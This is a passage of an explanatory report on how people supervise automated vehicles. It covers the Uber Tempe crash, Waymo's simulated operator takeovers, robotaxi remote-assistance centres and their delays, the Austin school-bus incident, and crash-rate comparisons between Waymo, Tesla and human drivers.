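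In a second IIHS experiment, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles, Fast Company Middle East reports. They typically responded in about three seconds, usually by nudging the steering wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, according to Quartz. The drivers had learned to respond promptly to the reminder and go back to what they were doing.

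Those three seconds are a poor guide to takeover time in an emergency. A driver can nudge a wheel without looking up, but has to look up and understand the traffic before choosing whether to brake or swerve. The eight to ten seconds that Bloomfield and colleagues give for a comfortable takeover are also a poor guide to Level 2, because they come from research on Level 3 systems, where the driver gets a request to take over.

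### What a late look costs

At 70 miles per hour a car covers 31.3 metres a second. If a stopped car blocks the lane ahead and the supervisor, who is watching, takes 2.5 seconds to recognise the problem and press the brake, the supervisor's car travels 78 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, takes another 70 metres (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). To avoid hitting the stopped car, the supervisor must start reacting when it is at least about 148 metres away.

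Suppose the supervisor is looking at a phone when the car passes the 148-metre mark, and looks up a little later. The takeover still takes 2.5 seconds, so the distance left for braking shrinks by the full distance the car travels during the delay.

| Supervisor looks up late by | Distance left for braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 70 m | Car just stops |
| 0.5 seconds | 54 m | 33 mph |
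| 1 second | 39 m | 47 mph |
| 2 seconds | 7 m | 66 mph |
| 2.5 seconds | None | 70 mph |

If a driver travelling at 70 miles per hour (31.3 metres per second) brakes half a second too late, a car that would have just stopped in time crashes at 33 miles per hour. The impact is this fast because a braking car covers most of its stopping distance while it is still going fast, and loses much of its speed in the last few metres. With braking at 7 metres per second squared, a delay of *t* seconds gives an impact speed, in metres per second, of the square root of 2 × 7 × 31.3 × *t*. This holds for delays up to about 2.2 seconds, beyond which the car hits before it starts braking.

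An eight-second takeover would need 320 metres in all. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels 156 metres in the five seconds that BlueCruise allowed before its first alert in San Antonio.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into an automated test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash using data from the car and video of the safety operator.

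The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar detected the woman about 107 metres away, 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber's software used an object's category to predict where it would go. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternated between the two before trying "bicycle". Each time it changed her category, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating a person who was walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object or as traffic moving along the next lane. Uber had not designed the software to anticipate people crossing away from a marked crossing, although it trained its operators to look out for them.

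The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then did not brake for one second. Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly the braking could build up. When a hazard called for more braking than these limits allowed, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard was real and the operator could take over. Uber worried that without this delay, false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began. By the time it ended, the system could no longer avoid the crash within its limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The car, which had already been slowing for a planned turn, hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

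Uber's design depended on the operator at this moment. She had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and it was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

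Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. An operator who needed 2.5 seconds to take over might have had little or no time to spare. But the car might not have had to stop, because the woman was walking out of its path and slowing moderately might have let her get clear.

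Simulations of the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking support this. Uber had the system switched off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo estimated that the system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of 20 variations in how the woman walked, the car missed her with no help from the driver, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. Volvo assumed perfectly working sensors and had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

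Uber had technical reasons for switching the system off. Its own radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brake unit could not prioritize conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems after the crash, before testing resumed that December.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car also carried a second person, who logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the logging to the driver, on a tablet, so that it could run more cars. The change left only one person to watch the road and gave that person a legitimate reason to look away from it. A camera filmed every operator, but managers seldom watched the video, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video. Uber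 had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. It also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, citing research that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Streaming a show for a whole trip could also be seen as a deliberate breach of the rules that has little to do with the limits of human vigilance. Both explanations are probably partly right. She had completed the same loop 73 times in automated mode, and she may well have learned from those trips that she could get away with it.

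When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

### Crashes that operators prevented

Evidence of operators succeeding is harder to find, because a prevented crash leaves little to investigate. Waymo tried to count such crashes by simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, almost all of them driven in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel.

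Whenever an operator took over, Waymo could simulate what would have happened if nobody had intervened. It ran the recorded sensor data through the software version the car had been using and simulated the next few seconds. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded position, Waymo replaced that road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have reacted, since a driver behind, for instance, would probably have braked. If the two still touched, Waymo counted a contact.

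In more than 99.9% of the takeovers, there would have been no contact in simulation without the operator's action. In 27 cases the operator prevented a simulated contact, and in two more the operator made a real contact less severe than the simulated one. Waymo counted those 29 cases as simulated contacts, alongside 18 other contacts that actually happened. The 27 prevented contacts amount to about one every 225,000 miles, or roughly one every 19 years at the average American's mileage.

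In simulation, 13 of the 29 prevented crashes carried at least a 10% chance of injury, and five of those would probably have set off an airbag. In one case a car came the wrong way down the road at night. In the simulation, the Waymo stopped and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour.

The operators were much better at preventing crashes with crossing or turning vehicles than rear-end crashes. Of the 15 contacts with crossing or turning vehicles, 14 were simulated and one happened. Of the 16 rear-end contacts, 14 happened, all of them when another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo. An operator can brake for a lorry that ignores a stop sign, but can do little to avoid being hit from behind by an inattentive driver.

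The figure of 27 depends on Waymo's own models of human behaviour, which gave each road user a single fixed response. A real driver might have reacted faster and avoided a simulated crash, or been distracted and caused one where the simulation showed no harm. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge errors in both directions. They also say that 6.1 million miles is too few to estimate the rate of severe crashes, and the data contained none, real or simulated. The simulations can't show how attentive the operators were between takeovers, or how often today's cars would need an operator to take over, because the software dates from 2019 and the roads had speed limits of 45 miles per hour or less. Waymo had driven only 65,000 miles without an operator, too few for a useful comparison with supervised driving.

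The evidence still favours having operators during testing. Even if half of the simulated contacts would never have happened, the operators prevented more than a dozen.

The work can injure test drivers. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) describes workplace-safety records, obtained by TechCrunch, that list at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. One driver needed 175 days off work after a Waymo braked hard for children in its path. Another had a hand near the wheel when the car unexpectedly reversed, and the spinning wheel caught his hand and bent it until he heard a crack. Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 of the injuries in 2025 (BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*).

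These records don't include hours worked, so they don't show whether the job is more dangerous than other driving work. They do show that two of Uber's choices in the Tempe crash involve trade-offs. Uber told its operators to hover their hands over the wheel so they could take over quickly, but a moving wheel can hurt hands held there. Zoox drivers said their cars were still braking hard in July 2026 for things that weren't there, the problem Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent.

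### Owners and trained operators

Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, taught them about fatigue, strictly limited their use of handheld devices and continually monitored them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues warn that the operators' record therefore does not predict how the general population would perform. An ordinary owner has not been selected this way, may be driving home tired after work, and can ignore the manual. The drivers in the Volvo study each had 90 minutes of individual training, probably more than most buyers get, and many still became distracted.

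Owners have some advantages over paid operators. They usually still drive manually part of the time, which keeps their skills up, and a short trip may end before their vigilance declines, while a paid operator may watch the road for hours. But an operator testing a prototype that makes frequent mistakes has more reason to stay alert than the owner of a polished system.

Training and rest are not enough by themselves. Uber's operator had completed a three-week course, and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired. Unlike Uber, Waymo continually checked its operators' condition while they worked. A private owner has no employer to do this, so any check on whether the owner is paying attention has to come from the car.

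## Supervising driverless cars from a remote centre

The staff in a robotaxi company's remote centre wait for requests for help from the cars, which avoids much of the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described. But this relies on each car's software to detect when it needs help, and the software will not send a request if it makes a mistake with high confidence.

Most public knowledge of these centres comes from letters that seven American companies wrote to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Some companies give their staff very little control over the vehicles. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff at the truck developer Aurora can only send information or advice, and that its trucks do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration.

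### One request, step by step

Waymo's letter to Markey gives the fullest account of how a request is handled. If a robotaxi comes to a lane blocked by cones, for example, and its software can't determine whether the way round is open, the car sends a question and its camera images to the remote centre. A dispatch program passes the question to an available assistant certified for that kind of task. The simplest tasks include checking whether the cabin is empty or clean, and the harder ones include suggesting a path round an obstacle.

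The car stays in control while it waits for a remote assistant to answer, so it can still brake for a pedestrian. Its software also keeps trying to resolve the situation. Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers, and that they sometimes send requests even when the software could confidently proceed.

If an answer arrives in time, the software checks it against what the sensors detect at that moment. In one example Waymo filmed, an assistant suggested a route, and the car waited to take it because a cyclist was about to enter the path. The assistant then returns to a pool and waits for the next request, which may come from a different car.

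Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Very little of that is network delay, which Waymo puts at a median of 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Most of the rest is the time a person needs to look at the scene and respond. A cyclist riding at 12 miles per hour covers about half a metre in the extra tenth of a second it takes to reach a centre abroad, but 27 metres in five seconds. Advice about moving traffic is therefore likely to be out of date when it arrives, however good the network is, so Waymo leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car.

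The situations that require remote help change as the software improves. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles. After its cars got better at changing lanes and steering around objects, that share fell to about 6%. The assistants' remaining work is presumably less routine.

An assistant also joins each scene without prior context and may have only seconds to understand it. Waymo scores its assistants on speed as well as accuracy, which gives them a reason to hurry.

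The companies check on their supervisors in different ways. As a simple test of presence, Waymo's dispatch program stops sending requests to an assistant who logs out. The shuttle company May Mobility keeps phones out of reach, blocks general web browsing and requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, whereas Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Tesla says in its letter that it has software that detects inattentive remote staff, but does not explain how it works.

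### What the companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey published his findings on 31 March 2026. None of the seven companies disclosed how often its remote staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. May Mobility argued that companies count interventions differently, so comparing their figures could mislead. Markey's office replied that the public can't judge how autonomous the cars are without these figures.

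Waymo's other figures do set an upper limit on the average human attention per ride. About 70 assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars give more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if every assistant were busy every minute, the average ride would get less than two minutes of human attention. The true figure must be lower, because the 70 include the team that deals with crashes and assistants spend some time waiting. The website Human Progress argues from the ratio of staff to cars that the system handles the vast majority of situations alone, and that seems right. But there could still be a few moments in which the person's answer matters a great deal.

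The companies were more open about network delays, though Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The table shows what Markey's office obtained and what each company's staff may do, according to its letter.

| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the centre, 80 ms back | Not published | No |
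| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | Not published | No, apart from an unused 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms | No |

Tesla's missing delay figure is the most important one, because a person who is steering has to react to what the camera shows. The longer delay to Waymo's overseas staff, which Markey's office also criticises, makes little difference because it adds only a tenth of a second to advice that takes seconds to prepare.

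The senator's objection about qualifications is stronger. About half of Waymo's assistants work in two cities in the Philippines, and Waymo requires them to hold a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. It trains them in local road rules and reserves the most complex emergencies for its American staff. No other company in the inquiry used staff abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and was working on a bill to set standards for delays, qualifications and where staff work.

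### Whether the car can reject bad advice

All seven companies gave Markey much the same assurance that the car does the driving and would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that even if its staff were looking at an outdated picture, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo said it tests its cars' ability to reject unsafe paths with every software release. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's guidelines.

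NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based on video, of an incident in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for those signals. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

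A Waymo sent a remote centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past the bus, and then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The car's ability to reject advice was little help here because it had asked the assistant what something was. If an assistant suggests a path with a cyclist in the way, the sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can refuse to move. But the software may have nothing better to check an assistant's answer against when the question is what something is, since it usually asks because it is uncertain. Waymo's cars sometimes ask when they could proceed without help, so the software may have had its own estimate and given the assistant's answer more weight. The NTSB's account doesn't establish whether this happened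 or why the assistant said "No".

Distance and foreign licences are unlikely explanations, because the assistant was in Michigan. Network delay is also unlikely. The bus stayed stopped while four other cars passed it, so a picture a fraction of a second old should still have shown it stopped.

The Waymo was stopped, as the law required, until the remote assistant's answer led it to break the law. A company could reduce this risk by letting one assistant keep a car stopped but requiring two to agree before it passes a possible school bus. This would take more staff time and hold up traffic whenever the vehicle turned out to be an ordinary parked bus.

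There is not enough evidence to blame bad advice for the whole problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* reports that the Austin school district had counted about two dozen incidents by January, none involving a collision. It does not report how many began with a question to an assistant. Waymo had filed a recall in December to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, and said changes it made by mid-November had already improved their behaviour around school buses. The January case happened after both. Waymo maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the bus on the morning of the January case, so human drivers break this rule too, but one morning can't show who breaks it more often.

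### Driving a car from a desk

If a car's software can't find any way forward, advice won't help, and somebody has to drive the car out remotely or go and fetch it. Tesla lets its remote staff drive, but describes this in its letter as a last resort in rare cases. The staff first try smaller commands, such as nudging the car a short distance, changing its destination or restarting its systems.

A Tesla operator must prove their identity with a hardware device before taking direct control. The car must be stationary or nearly so (the letter gives both "stationary" and a limit of 2 miles per hour). The system also checks the connection quality and the car's condition, then limits the speed to 10 miles per hour. These checks act as an interlock on remote driving, though apparently not a hardware one, since according to the letter, the automated driving system grants access. If that system has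 stopped working, the remote driver may be unable to take control.

The speed limit makes crashes milder but does not prevent them. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin that happened while remote operators were driving. TechCrunch found them in reports that Tesla had previously kept confidential. In July 2025, a remote operator took over after the safety monitor in the car asked for help, then sped up, drove over the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 miles per hour. Neither car had passengers. A crash at 10 miles per hour involves a ninth of the energy of one at 30, so the limit is a sensible precaution.

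Both cars crashed despite having a safety monitor aboard as well as a remote driver. Two cases are too few to show how risky remote driving is, and Tesla has not disclosed how often its staff do it.

Waymo has built a much more limited tool for a car that has stopped beside the hard shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can make the car move forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the traffic lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

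Tesla is likely to need remote driving more as it replaces ordinary cars with Cybercabs, because nobody can climb into a stuck Cybercab and drive it away. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for the slow start to private sales at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026. *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs* (Pappas, 2026) reports that a Tesla operator currently connects to a stuck car and drives it remotely. *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (凤凰网, 2026) relays a CNBC report in which Musk compared this to driving a radio-controlled car and warned that opening the function to everybody on the internet would be dangerous.

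Tesla counts more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Musk did not say how often they get stuck. He said the software that private owners will need to rescue a stuck car was still a week or two from completion (Levin, *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*). If that software lets owners steer, they will be doing a job for which Tesla trains and drug-tests its own staff and audits their work.

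### When many cars ask at once

A small staff can serve a large fleet because the cars' problems are usually unrelated, so only a few cars need help at any moment. The companies keep the real rates secret, but suppose that each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, and each request takes an assistant one minute. The centre would get 50 requests a minute, which would keep 50 of its 70 assistants busy on average. The number of busy assistants would vary by chance, typically by about seven (the square root of 50) in either direction, so a car would hardly ever have to wait.

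Now suppose something happens across the whole area that causes each car to send questions twice as often. The centre gets 100 questions a minute and can answer only 70, so the queue grows by 30 cars a minute. The centre would need 100 assistants to keep up.

If waiting cars stand still and generate no more questions, the queue grows more and more slowly. After half an hour about 500 cars are waiting. The queue levels off at about 830, when the 2,100 cars still moving generate the 70 questions a minute that the staff can answer. Unusual events may also produce harder questions, and the last row of the table shows what happens if each answer takes two minutes.

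| Invented conditions, 3,000 cars and 70 assistants | Cars eventually waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| One question an hour, one minute each | Almost none | Almost none |
| Two questions an hour, one minute each | 830 | 12 minutes |
| Two questions an hour, two minutes each | 1,880 | 54 minutes |

Real queues should be shorter if cars keep resolving most questions themselves, as Waymo says they do. But the example shows how quickly a centre can go from having plenty of spare staff to leaving much of its fleet stranded.

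A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant first. The power cut set off so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood in the road waiting for an answer.

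The power cut led many cars to send Waymo's assistants the same question at once. It also blocked the streets, so the stopped cars did more harm than they would have on an ordinary day. Because the assistants serve the whole fleet, a backlog in one city could also delay answers to cars in another.

Hiring more people is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. In the invented example, a centre staffed for twice the usual number of questions would have half its staff idle on an ordinary day. China's trial rule required one supervisor for every three cars, though Human Progress says the rule has since been loosened. At that ratio, 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people on duty, twenty times as many as the ordinary load would keep busy.

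Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more staff or passes work to another centre. Limiting the number of cars in service works like an interlock on starting, because a car doesn't begin a trip unless the centre has the capacity to support it. The limit should work well when demand builds up gradually on a busy evening, but it is less useful in a sudden power cut, when hundreds of cars may already be carrying passengers.

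A company can also program its cars to ask fewer questions. Waymo said after the power cut that it would give its cars information about outages so that they could cross dead junctions more decisively. That seems reasonable, because the rule for a dead traffic light is simple and the cars had already followed it thousands of times. It is hard to know whether cars should ask less often in other situations, because the companies don't publish how often an assistant's answer prevents a mistake or how often it causes one, as it did in Austin.

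Tesla cited the San Francisco power cut in a February 2026 filing to California's utilities commission, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). Its Bay Area service has a licensed driver behind the wheel of every car and also uses remote operators. A driver in the car can cross a junction where the traffic lights are out without waiting for anyone, but a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 3,000 drivers on duty.

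## Crash records of road vehicles with nobody at the wheel

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, enough to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers, at least for the more common kinds of crash. The crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven (the exposure). The same cars can appear much safer than human drivers or nearly twice as dangerous, depending on which crashes are counted.

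### Why raw counts mislead

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until June 2025, it covered almost any physical contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes damage above a set amount ($1,000 in California and Texas), and many don't report even those crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites an estimate that more than half of American crashes, and about a third of those that injure someone, are not reported to the police.

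Many of the reported collisions are very minor. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour.

A serious injury in the federal data may have little to do with how the robotaxi drove. In Miami Beach in July 2026, a car making a U-turn knocked down a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into the front of a Waymo that had already stopped. Waymo had to file a report because the cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces that report.

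Local tallies can undercount crashes. Austin's public dashboard showed one collision involving an automated vehicle in 2026 by early June, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo's published rates imply that its cars alone had about four injury crashes there between January and June.

Incident totals also depend on the size of the fleet. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* compares 18 reported incidents for Tesla with roughly 697 for Waymo. Waymo had about 3,000 robotaxis at the time, while observers had seen 31 of Tesla's on the road in the previous week.

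It is also easy to confuse crashes per mile with crashed vehicles per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company's rate is for crashed vehicles, because it counts only the company's own vehicles and miles. Waymo points out that in 2022 American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with the lower figure makes the fleet look more than 70% worse, relative to human drivers, than it is.

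### The insurers' study of Waymo

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, who work with IIHS, the insurers' research body, produced the most thorough comparison by people outside Waymo, covering July 2021 to December 2024. The federal database held 1,692 records for that period, but many were duplicates, because companies filed updates and two companies sometimes had to report the same crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or occurred while a person was driving, and two more that lacked a usable description. They still counted a car as driving itself if a safety operator had taken over only to avoid the crash.

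They read the remaining 736 descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they did not. Crashes that set off an airbag always counted, as did doubtful cases. In total, 159 crashes (22%) counted, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel.

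Waymo was the only company that published enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Its driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The comparison with human drivers used police-reported crashes and government mileage estimates for the same urban areas and years, totalling about 222 billion miles. It excluded motorways because driverless Waymos did not use them at the time.

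| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75% lower) |
| With a known injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68% to 89% lower) |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower (60% to 94% lower) |
| Running into the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower (63% to 98% lower) |
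| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower (65% lower to 3% higher) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher (62% lower to 269% higher) |

The confidence interval accounts only for chance. Chance can't plausibly explain the overall difference, but three crashes with cyclists are too few to tell whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than human drivers around cyclists. The gap varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

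The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes a person would have reported. Counting all 372 crashes of driverless Waymos in their sample would give 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. But Waymo's rate would still be below the human rate unless the researchers wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they left out. Across all companies, 16% of the excluded crashes had some police involvement on record. If that share holds for Waymo, adding those crashes back would still leave its rate about 44% below the human rate.

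Other limitations are harder to quantify. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this difference. The cars were also empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, which left fewer people to injure. This is a real benefit of driverless cars, but it isn't evidence of how well they drive.

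### Waymo's own figures

In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers on the same types of road in the same places. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The method gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate to allow for the third that go unreported.

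Waymo now updates this comparison regularly on its website. Its release through December 2025 covered 170.7 million miles and reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 83% fewer in which an airbag went off, and 82% fewer with any injury. The release through June 2026 covered over 50% more miles and reported reductions of 95%, 82% and 82%.

The benchmark predicts 58 crashes with a serious or fatal injury over 271.3 million miles, and Waymo counts about three. That count may rise, because Waymo takes injury severity from police reports and leaves out crashes for which it does not yet have a report.

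Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study's is 1.27. The IIHS figure is an average over a much larger urban area that includes Oakland, and it isn't adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo also counts more of its own crashes as injury crashes than the study does, because it includes every alleged injury. The resulting reductions, 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by the IIHS study's, are therefore closer than the benchmarks are. Even Waymo's higher count of its own crashes, 0.67 per million miles, is about 47% below the lower human benchmark, although the periods differ.

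Airbag deployments are probably the best single check on these crash records. An airbag either goes off or doesn't, so counting deployments doesn't require guessing which crashes a reasonable person would report, and it goes off whether or not the car has passengers. Insurance claims show a similar pattern. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so having newer cars explains little of the difference.

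A supervisor could do little about most of the crashes that remain. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at junctions, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 88 in front-to-rear collisions, compared with 169 predicted. In most of the front-to-rear crashes in the IIHS study, another vehicle ran into the Waymo. Safety operators in Waymo's 2019 tests could seldom prevent crashes of this kind.

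An average human driver is a modest standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this criticism in its title, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating human drivers does not by itself make a car safe. Waymo defends the comparison as a measure of its effect on the roads as they are now. That comparison is reasonable for deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but deciding whether to require a safety operator depends on how a driverless Waymo compares with the same car with an operator aboard.

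Nobody outside the company can make that comparison properly, because Waymo's published mileage covers only driverless operation. Across all companies in the IIHS data, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 4 of the 53 reportable crashes with a driver aboard and 17 of the 105 without one. Operators braking before their car hits something could explain the difference. But the numbers are small enough that it could be chance, and the companies drove in different places.

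### Tesla in Austin

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety operator in the car, whom it calls a safety monitor. By mid-January 2026 the fleet had driven an estimated 800,000 miles, nearly all of them with a monitor aboard, and Tesla had reported 14 crashes. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, calculates that this is one crash every 57,000 miles. According to Tesla's safety report, an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would be about four in 800,000 miles.

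The headline "4x worse" is weaker than it looks, because the 14 crashes include a car backing into an object at 1 mile per hour and a bus hitting a stationary Tesla. If only 22% of them met the IIHS test for a reportable crash, as in the IIHS sample, there would be three, or 3.75 per million miles, compared with 3.48 for human drivers in Austin. If all 14 met it, the rate would be 17.5, five times the human one. The true rate is probably between these two. Tesla's service began in the same month that NHTSA raised its reporting thresholds, so Tesla's reports should already leave out some of the trivial contacts that are common in the IIHS sample.

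For most of this period outsiders couldn't check, because Tesla had its crash descriptions withheld as confidential business information. After one crash, in which a car turning right hit an SUV at 2 miles per hour, Tesla first reported only property damage and later added that somebody had gone to hospital. In May 2026 Tesla released 17 descriptions, and Electrek, which had criticised the secrecy, concluded that most of the crashes were not the software's fault.

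Tesla began to remove the monitors, but the fleet without them stayed very small. Electrek counted 14 such cars in June 2026. In July, Tesla's head of AI told investors that the company had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

That proves little, as a standard calculation shows. If a fleet's true rate is *r* crashes per mile, its chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So for a fleet with no crashes in *n* miles, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 380,000 miles, the limit is 7.9 crashes per million miles, more than double the rate of human drivers in Austin. If "notable" means a crash with an injury, human drivers in Austin would have had about a 58% chance of covering the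 same distance without one.

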